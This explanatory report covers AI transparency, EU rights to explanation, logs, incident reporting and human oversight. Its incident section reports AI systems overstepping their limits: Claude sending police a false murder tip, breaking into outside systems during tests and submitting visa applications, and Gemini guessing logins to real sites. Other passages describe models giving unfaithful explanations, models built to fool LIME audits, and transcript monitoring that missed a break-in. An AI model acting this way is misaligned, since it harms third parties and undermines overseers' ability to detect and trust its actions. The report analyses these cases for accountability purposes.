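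A high score means that a company disclosed information, not that its model is safe. A company can even earn a point by saying that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

Developers disclose even less about agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents. They relied on public sources and corrections from developers and did not test the agents. They found no information for 17% of all items and 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Some of these developers may run tests without publishing the results, so the figure does not show how many failed to test.

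The index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI for 21 of the 30 agents. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left this to the customer. The index describes the market at the end of 2025, seven months before Article 50 took effect, so it does not show that anyone broke the law. But Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people are told, and a platform that sells ready-made agents in the EU can no longer simply leave disclosure to the customer.

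### Where disclosure breaks down

The developer usually chooses which tests to run and which results to report. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Commercial incentives explain much of this gap, since a high score on a mathematics test attracts customers and a documented risk may help someone suing the developer.

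Even the published scores are hard to interpret, because none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test questions also appeared in the training data. If a model has seen many of the answers, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. An outsider could look for memorization by rerunning the test with altered questions, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

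System cards can also go out of date, because they describe a model as it was at release and developers keep updating their models afterwards. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI are among the companies that publish no versioning protocol, so a business building on their models may struggle to tell which version a test result describes. The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for regulators current, but the public system card can still be out of date.

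Agents make the problem worse because their behaviour also depends on their tools, their memory and the permissions a customer gives them, so a product can change a great deal while the underlying model stays the same. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A buyer may learn from the underlying model's card that the model refuses to write malware, but not whether the agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

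### The case for secrecy

Companies have serious reasons to withhold some of this information. Training data and methods are costly to develop and easy for a competitor to copy from a good description. A detailed list of sources also exposes a company to copyright suits. Information about safeguards can help attackers get around them, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which ruins the test. But withholding test questions conflicts with the demand that outsiders be able to repeat a test.

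It is less clear how far these reasons justify current practice. IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that the differences reflect company choices more than outside constraints, but this is only partly convincing. IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a company that spends far more to lead the field has more to lose from imitation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points in this area as the others, which suggests that companies benefit more from openness in some markets than in others.

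Security is a weaker reason for withholding general information. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Knowing that a company restricts and logs access to its model would give a thief little help, unlike a map of its servers.

Most of the dispute is easier to resolve if developers can disclose information without publishing it. A regulator can read a full description of the training data under a duty of confidentiality, and an outside evaluator can receive test questions that the developer keeps off the internet. The EU's documentation form already works roughly this way. The public could get the results, the test method and the name of whoever checked them, but not the questions.

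The drawback is that the public has to rely on the few people with access, who need the expertise to understand what they receive and the willingness to challenge it.

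## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Technical documentation and system cards describe a system in general, but a rejected applicant needs to know what happened in her own case. EU law sometimes gives her a right to an explanation. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain came from a case about a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

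An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had classed her as not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, but lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". There were also clear signs that its account was wrong, because the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

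CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined, saying the company had already told her enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since losing the case. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a long list that included the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account.

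The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people like CK a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62). A company that invokes a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. Austria could therefore no longer apply its rule generally denying access when a trade secret was at stake.

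The words "actually applied" mattered most to CK because the credit agency now had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the result it had sent her. But the judgment gives her few ways to check the new explanation herself. A false explanation in plain language can be as clear as a true one, and telling them apart may require an authority with access to the model. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave the agency four weeks to comply.

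### When the GDPR right applies

CK's right to an explanation depended on Article 22, which since the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment has also applied to credit bureaus whose scores lenders nearly always follow. The court also reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, so a bureau in SCHUFA's position needs one of three grounds: a contract with the person that makes the automated decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or the person's explicit consent. SCHUFA's only possible ground was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this statute was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

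Violating the prohibition can lead to large fines. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings, which cost them their income from the platform. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

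A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves every output. According to Rijo, European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". But if a loan officer weighs the score seriously and sometimes departs from it, the applicant probably loses the GDPR right to an explanation of the score, and may know less about her refusal than if the decision had been fully automated.

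### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The system must be high-risk under Annex III and outside the critical infrastructure category, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

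The article covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output, while a recital in the Act's preamble adds the word "mainly". Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian consumer protection ministry, conclude that the binding article prevails. On their reading, the article applies if the output played more than a minor part in the result, even if a person made the final decision. A bank would then have to explain at what stage it used the score, how much freedom the loan officer had to depart from it, and how the officer used that freedom.

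| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The individual whose data the company processed | The person affected by the decision, possibly including a company |
| Whom | The controller, which can be a credit bureau | The deployer |
| About what | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
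| Does a human decision-maker remove the right? | Usually, if that person has real influence | No, if the output still mattered to the decision |

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of a public body whose software flags possible benefit fraud for officials to investigate. The GDPR right may not apply, because officials make the final decision, but Article 86 could. AlgoSoc also warns that organisations may avoid Article 86 by arguing that their system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. Hospes and colleagues point out that this argument is not available for Annex III systems that profile people, so it should not help a credit bureau.

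It is less clear whom to ask for an explanation when one company sells a score to another, as when a credit bureau sells one to a lender. Hospes and colleagues think the applicant can probably ask the bureau, since it runs the system. But the bureau can explain only the score, not what else the lender considered.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for guidelines that would push deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot use their right to complain to an authority if they know nothing about a possible breach. This is a fair point, because Article 86 does not define the "main elements" of a decision.

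### When people can rely on Article 86

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so read literally, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the high-risk rules for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect before then. Even after that date, Article 111's exemption for older systems that have not changed significantly seems to cover Article 86 too, so a bank that keeps an old scoring model may not have to explain its decisions under the Act.

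A Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 applied to the company's automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court hearing the case sent the CJEU 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In May, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) said that neither this case nor a second one could succeed under Article 86 yet.

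Loan applicants have a newer right that does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, they can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that the assessment only has to involve automated processing, so applicants keep the right even when a human makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so it will probably matter less for consumer loans than for hiring.

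US law gives people no general right to an explanation, but lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 and 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator warned lenders that using a complex model did not exempt them from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions. In February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

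### Counterfactual explanations

When the CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, it described what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). It looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. A computer does this by searching for the altered data x′ that minimise

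λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term penalises scores far from y′, and d(x, x′) measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The computer increases λ, the weight on the squared term, until the score is close enough to y′. This method needs only the model's outputs, so the company does not have to reveal how the model works.

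Suppose a bank uses this formula, with a pass mark of 320:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands of euros − 40 × missed payments

An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 300 + 60 − 80 = 280, so the bank rejects her. If she had missed only one payment, she would have scored 320 and passed. She would also have passed if she had missed two payments but earned 50,000 euros.

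Which change is smaller depends on how the bank compares euros with missed payments. Wachter and co-authors suggest dividing each change by how much that item typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and missed payments by one, the income change counts as 2 and the payment change as 1, so the bank would tell the applicant about the missed payment. If incomes typically vary by 25,000 euros, the income change counts as 0.8, so the bank would tell the applicant about their income instead.

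Both explanations are true, which lets a company choose the more convenient one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this risk "explanation hacking". It also warns against treating a counterfactual as advice, because changing one fact about a person often changes others. For example, the applicant could raise her income by changing jobs, but a more complicated model might then rate her lower for having a new employer.

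### Feature attribution

Feature attribution instead divides the result among the facts that contributed to it. This is simple with the bank's formula once there is someone to compare the applicant with. A person who earns 40,000 euros and has missed no payments scores 380, 100 points more than the applicant. The applicant's lower income accounts for 20 of those points and her missed payments for 80, so missed payments look like the main reason.

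The choice of comparison can reverse that conclusion. Someone who earns 70,000 euros and has missed one payment scores 400. The gap is now 120 points. Income accounts for 80 of them and missed payments for 40, so the applicant's income now looks like the main reason, even though she and the formula are the same.

Most real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, so attribution methods approximate them. LIME, a widely used method, creates slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs and reports the weights. LIME would find the true weights in the bank's formula, 2 and −40, but for a more complicated model the weights describe only roughly the model's outputs for people similar to the applicant.

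### Whether explanations match the real reasons

An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents how the model reached its result, even if that result is unfair. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation of a discriminatory model shows the discrimination, which is one reason a company might prefer an unfaithful explanation.

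A counterfactual is easy to check because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered data and see whether the result changes. An auditor needs the same version of the model and the applicant's original data, which company logs can help provide.

Attribution methods are easier to fool. LIME, for example, tests a model with artificial data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could detect this data and discriminated only when judging real people. One of them used German credit data and judged applicants by gender. In many cases, LIME presented a harmless feature as the most important one. The experiment shows that a dishonest company could deceive people who rely on LIME, but it does not show how often ordinary attributions mislead.

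When a large language model is asked why it rejected someone, its answer is newly generated text, not a record of the calculation. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, tested such explanations by nudging GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for example by having the user suggest one. Across 13 tasks, the user's suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned what had influenced them and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

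Both models are very old, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current ones. The problem persists, though, and also affects the reasoning traces of AI agents. An employer that screens CVs with a language model should therefore not pass on the model's own account as the reason for a rejection. Instead, it could change one item in the CV and run the screening again to see whether the result changes, repeating this several times if the model's answers vary.

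### Whether an explanation helps people contest a decision

The CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision. An accurate explanation can still be of little use for this. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which means changing something to get a better result next time. In the bank example, the income figure helps with recourse, because the applicant could apply again when she earns more. She could contest the missed payments, because if the bank recorded one of them by mistake, her correct score is 320 and she should have passed.

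Someone claiming discrimination needs other counterfactuals, usually about characteristics they cannot change. A rejected job applicant would want to know whether she would have got an interview if she were a man, or white, or both. Changing both characteristics may alter the outcome even if changing either one alone would not, so checking every combination takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A company that discloses only the smallest change that would have reversed its decision may never mention the one relevant to a discrimination claim.

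Even a suspicious explanation rarely proves that the decision was wrong. Suppose the bank's explanation shows that it would have accepted someone almost identical to the applicant. One of the two decisions may be a mistake, but the mistake could be accepting the other person. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Counterfactuals, LIME and a related method can reveal errors somewhere among similar cases, but cannot show that the applicant's own case is one of them.

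Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a company, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is an error in the person's data, such as a wrongly recorded payment. Another is relevant information the model never received, such as the drafts of an essay that software has flagged as AI-written.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. A bank that retrains its model with different arbitrary settings may get one that is just as accurate overall but treats some applicants differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 such models accept an applicant and 70 reject her. If she deserves the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her; otherwise 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That seems a good reason for a person to review her case, but she cannot get the figure unless the bank compares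 such models and tells her the result.

Some practical evidence suggests that access to data helps. In a study published by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2013, helpers reviewed credit reports with 1,001 consumers. About a quarter of the consumers found an error that could have affected their score, and about a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing it. The consumers had expert help that most rejected applicants lack, and they were checking their data rather than an explanation of a model.

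Experiments on explanations have often measured people's opinions rather than whether they successfully challenged decisions. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people an imaginary loan decision and found that explanations improved their view of how fairly they had been informed, while being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. Neither result shows that explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. A company could also use a reassuring explanation to discourage a justified complaint.

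Technical explanations may not help even trained readers much. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) opposes using them with consumers. It describes research in which lawyers received texts that marked the passages most relevant to an AI's classification. The lawyers were used to working with facts, arguments and evidence, and the marked passages gave them none of these.

A more promising idea is to let people test the model themselves. Huang and Grote, as well as Freiesleben and colleagues, propose giving each person a limited number of queries. The applicant could then enter her correct payment record, or a different gender, and see whether the result changes. She wouldn't have to rely on the company to choose the explanation.

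The limit is necessary because queries can reveal the model. If the bank in the example returned exact scores, the applicant could work out the whole formula from her own score and two more queries, one with a different income and one with a different number of missed payments. The bank could reduce this risk by answering only "pass" or "fail". The applicant could still find out whether the bank refused the loan because of the disputed payment, but she would then have to convince someone at the bank that her version of the record was correct.

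## Logs, monitoring and incident reports

A rejected applicant who thinks the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment needs a record of the data the model received when it scored her. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to create such records. It also requires providers to monitor their systems' performance after sale and report the most serious failures to an authority.

### What a system must record

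Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Logs from these systems must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

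The provider of a credit-scoring tool therefore has a lot of freedom. In the earlier example, the bank refused an applicant because it gave her 280 points and she needed 320. An investigator needs six things to reconstruct that refusal.

| Item | Example | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income of 30,000 euros, two missed payments | Finding errors in the data |
| Model version | The formula the bank used that day | Repeating the calculation |
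| Output | 280 points | Comparing it with the repeated calculation |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, but not the payment history | Judging whether the reviewer could have noticed an error |
| What the reviewer did | Clicked "confirm refusal" | Telling a real decision from a formality |
| When | Score at 10:02:05, click at 10:02:11 | Seeing how long the reviewer took |

The investigator can use the input, version and output to repeat the calculation with the correct payment record. She needs the other items to judge whether the loan officer had any chance of catching the mistake. The six seconds suggest that the officer didn't look, though she might have read the file earlier that morning.

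If the tool uses a large language model, the investigator needs the model's name, the standing instructions the company gave it, its settings, and any documents it retrieved to identify the version. Saving the output also matters more with these models, because the same model may answer differently the second time.

### Why a log may not support a legal finding

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 without answering the legal question. Suppose two banks' logs contain the same line, "refusal sent, 10:02", and an authority wants to know whether a person could have stopped each refusal. At one bank, a loan officer had the authority to stop the letter and ten minutes to do it. At the other, the software sent the letter before anyone could act. Because the lines are identical, the authority cannot tell from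 them which refusal a person could have stopped.

Janssen concludes that a record must do two things to support a finding about particular events. It must connect the events to the relevant legal category, for example by showing that a file contained protected personal data, and it must capture the relation on which the finding depends. Suppose one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a merger, another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, and a log shows that each did so. The company has a problem only if information from the documents reached the message, so the log would also have to trace that flow.

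In a common design for tamper-evident logs, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an entry breaks the chain. An intact chain is good evidence that nobody changed the log afterwards, but the log may have omitted the relevant facts from the start.

The argument is close to true by definition, since a record that omits a fact cannot establish it. How much it matters depends on how often real logs omit such facts, and Janssen has no results on that yet. The planned experiment would give three expert panels the same cases. The first panel would get only an action log, the second would also get a record of how information flowed, and the third would get both plus the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial by the report's own standard.

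Investigators can also look beyond the log. A staff rota, a list of permissions and an interview with the loan officer might settle whether she could have intervened. This approach is less promising for software agents that take thousands of actions unsupervised. Even a well-structured record can be false or incomplete, so Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary. The criterion also leaves out fairness, which depends on a pattern across many decisions.

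### Who holds the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers that are financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law requires (European Commission, *Article 26*).

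The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with how long disputes can last. The SCHUFA applicant waited 20 months for the data protection commissioner's first decision. A company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted hers more than a year before that decision. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may be able to study a system's design long after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

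A bigger problem is that both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control. A bank that uses a scoring tool over the internet may hold little more than the scores, while the inputs and version history are on the provider's servers. Under Article 86, the bank must still explain the decision. If the tool calls another company's language model, a third organisation may hold part of the record. If the bank instead runs the software on its own computers, it has the logs and the provider does not, even though the provider must investigate serious incidents.

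Neither article gives one company a right to the other's logs. Before buying the tool, a careful bank will therefore agree in the contract on who can access the logs and who must preserve them after a complaint. A court may later order a company to disclose evidence, but the order is of little use if the company has already deleted the logs.

### Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents

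Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a plan in the technical documentation. A credit-scoring tool may become less accurate after a recession, for example, because people with the same income and payment history now default more often. The provider can detect this only if banks report which borrowers defaulted. Article 72 allows the data to come from deployers, such as these banks, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to pass on relevant information.

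If a deployer, such as a bank, has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the deployer.

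A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts. A hiring tool that discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident, but the provider would have to report the breach before any court had found one, so providers will probably report deaths more reliably than discrimination.

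Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice adds specific deadlines for its signatories.

| Rule | Event | Latest report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Most serious incidents | 15 days | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
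| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Other serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
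| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

The two state laws cover far fewer events than Article 73. SB 53, for example, does not count discrimination in hiring as a critical safety incident. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries that occur because a developer lost control of a model or an outsider stole or tampered with it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

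A quick first report need not be complete, so New York's 72-hour deadline may be less harsh than it looks next to California's 15 days. Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete initial report. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident, which can take longer than the reporting and investigation that follow.

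### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its maker, the US company Anthropic, was running an automated test in which the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

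One of the pages described a murder and had a form for tips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

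Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. Police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached homicide investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

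According to the police's dates, detection took 72 days and notification took another nine. The notification would have met a 15-day deadline running from discovery but missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before detection. The tip probably fell outside all the laws in the table, since it injured nobody and the model was not deceiving its developer to evade controls.

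Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this case and others in which Claude exploited software flaws or worked around website restrictions. It calls their impact minimal. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view might change. That explanation may be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known it.

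Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, began moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment, and changed its training. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. This is a useful check, but the company designed the tools with those cases in mind, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of mistakes.

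Incidents can be hard to find even when the logs exist. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet and broken into outside systems. It found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

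The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 working years, so developers have little choice but to use AI for much of this review. They depend on the reviewing model to recognise misconduct and on staff to give it the right transcripts.

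The October disclosures also prompted new federal demands. One Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents, but it named no penalty for companies that don't (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

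Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications seem to fit, because the model was supposed to use a practice form. The police tip is less clear, because Anthropic's instructions did not forbid using forms. The guidance also covers near misses, which could reveal a recurring weakness before anyone is hurt.

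### Whistleblowers

A company may also find an incident and not disclose it. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google says the model stopped each time. According to Bot Mutiny, Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Employees who know about such an incident can give regulators a second source of information, if they won't lose their jobs for speaking up.

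Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. People can also report directly to an authority. Those who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

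SB 53 protects a smaller group, employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. But these employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, whereas protection under the EU directive depends on a suspected breach. Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The RAISE Act has no such provisions, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law.

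Legal protection for whistleblowers matters partly because companies have used contracts to discourage criticism. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could have lost their vested equity under their exit agreements if they disparaged the company. But whistleblowers can report only what they know, so no legal protection would have revealed the Philadelphia tip in August, when apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed it.

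### Privacy, storage and fear of liability

Logs detailed enough to be useful also intrude on people's privacy. A record that can be used to reconstruct a hiring decision contains the applicant's CV, and a chatbot's log may contain someone's medical worries. Recording what a reviewer saw and how long she took also lets her employer monitor her minute by minute. Companies can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, restricting access and deleting records on schedule. But an applicant who complains late may need records that the company has already deleted. It seems better to keep records of contested decisions longer than to keep everyone's data for years.

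Storing records of ordinary decisions is a smaller problem. A bank that saves 20 kilobytes for each of a million loan applications needs 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Agents produce much longer records, and Anthropic's search suggests that having people or software read them costs more than storing them.

The most serious drawback is legal risk. A candid incident report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A company that expects to be sued may write a vaguer report or avoid investigating too closely.

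One solution comes from aviation, where US pilots who unintentionally break a rule can avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. Accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar rule for AI could protect reports of near misses and leave injured people free to sue. The White House task force moved in this direction in November 2026, when it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

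That recommendation cannot stop private lawsuits or cases brought by states, and federal prosecutors remain a concern. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that in December the Justice Department told companies to detect and fix problems quickly and to be ready to explain their AI tools to prosecutors. A company's lawyers may therefore still advise its engineers to write down as little as possible.

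## What a human overseer must be able to do

Human oversight should stop a wrong output before it does harm, whereas logs and incident reports mostly help afterwards. Catching an error in time is hard for a loan officer who confirms a refusal six seconds after the score appears. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that gives overseers five abilities. Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversight and support them.

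### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, under which oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an exam-marking tool and an insulin pump can have different controls.

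The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice faults. A loan officer should know, for example, that a scoring tool is less accurate for applicants with short credit histories. She should also be able to notice that refusals have doubled since Monday's software update, which is difficult if she sees only one file at a time.

An overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The bias is well known from aviation, and people don't have to be lazy to have it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a system has proved reliable, it is rational to give more attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

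A warning on the screen may not do much against this. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in a non-binding guide that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs on purpose. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because deliberate errors in live use could lead to real mistakes. But doctors who know it is a test will probably look more carefully than on an ordinary working day.

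Interpreting an output correctly means, for instance, knowing whether a score of 280 against a pass mark of 320 indicates a serious risk of default or a borderline case. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding the system's inputs, which Article 14 does not mention, can matter just as much. An officer who understands the score but cannot see the payment history will not find a wrongly recorded missed payment.

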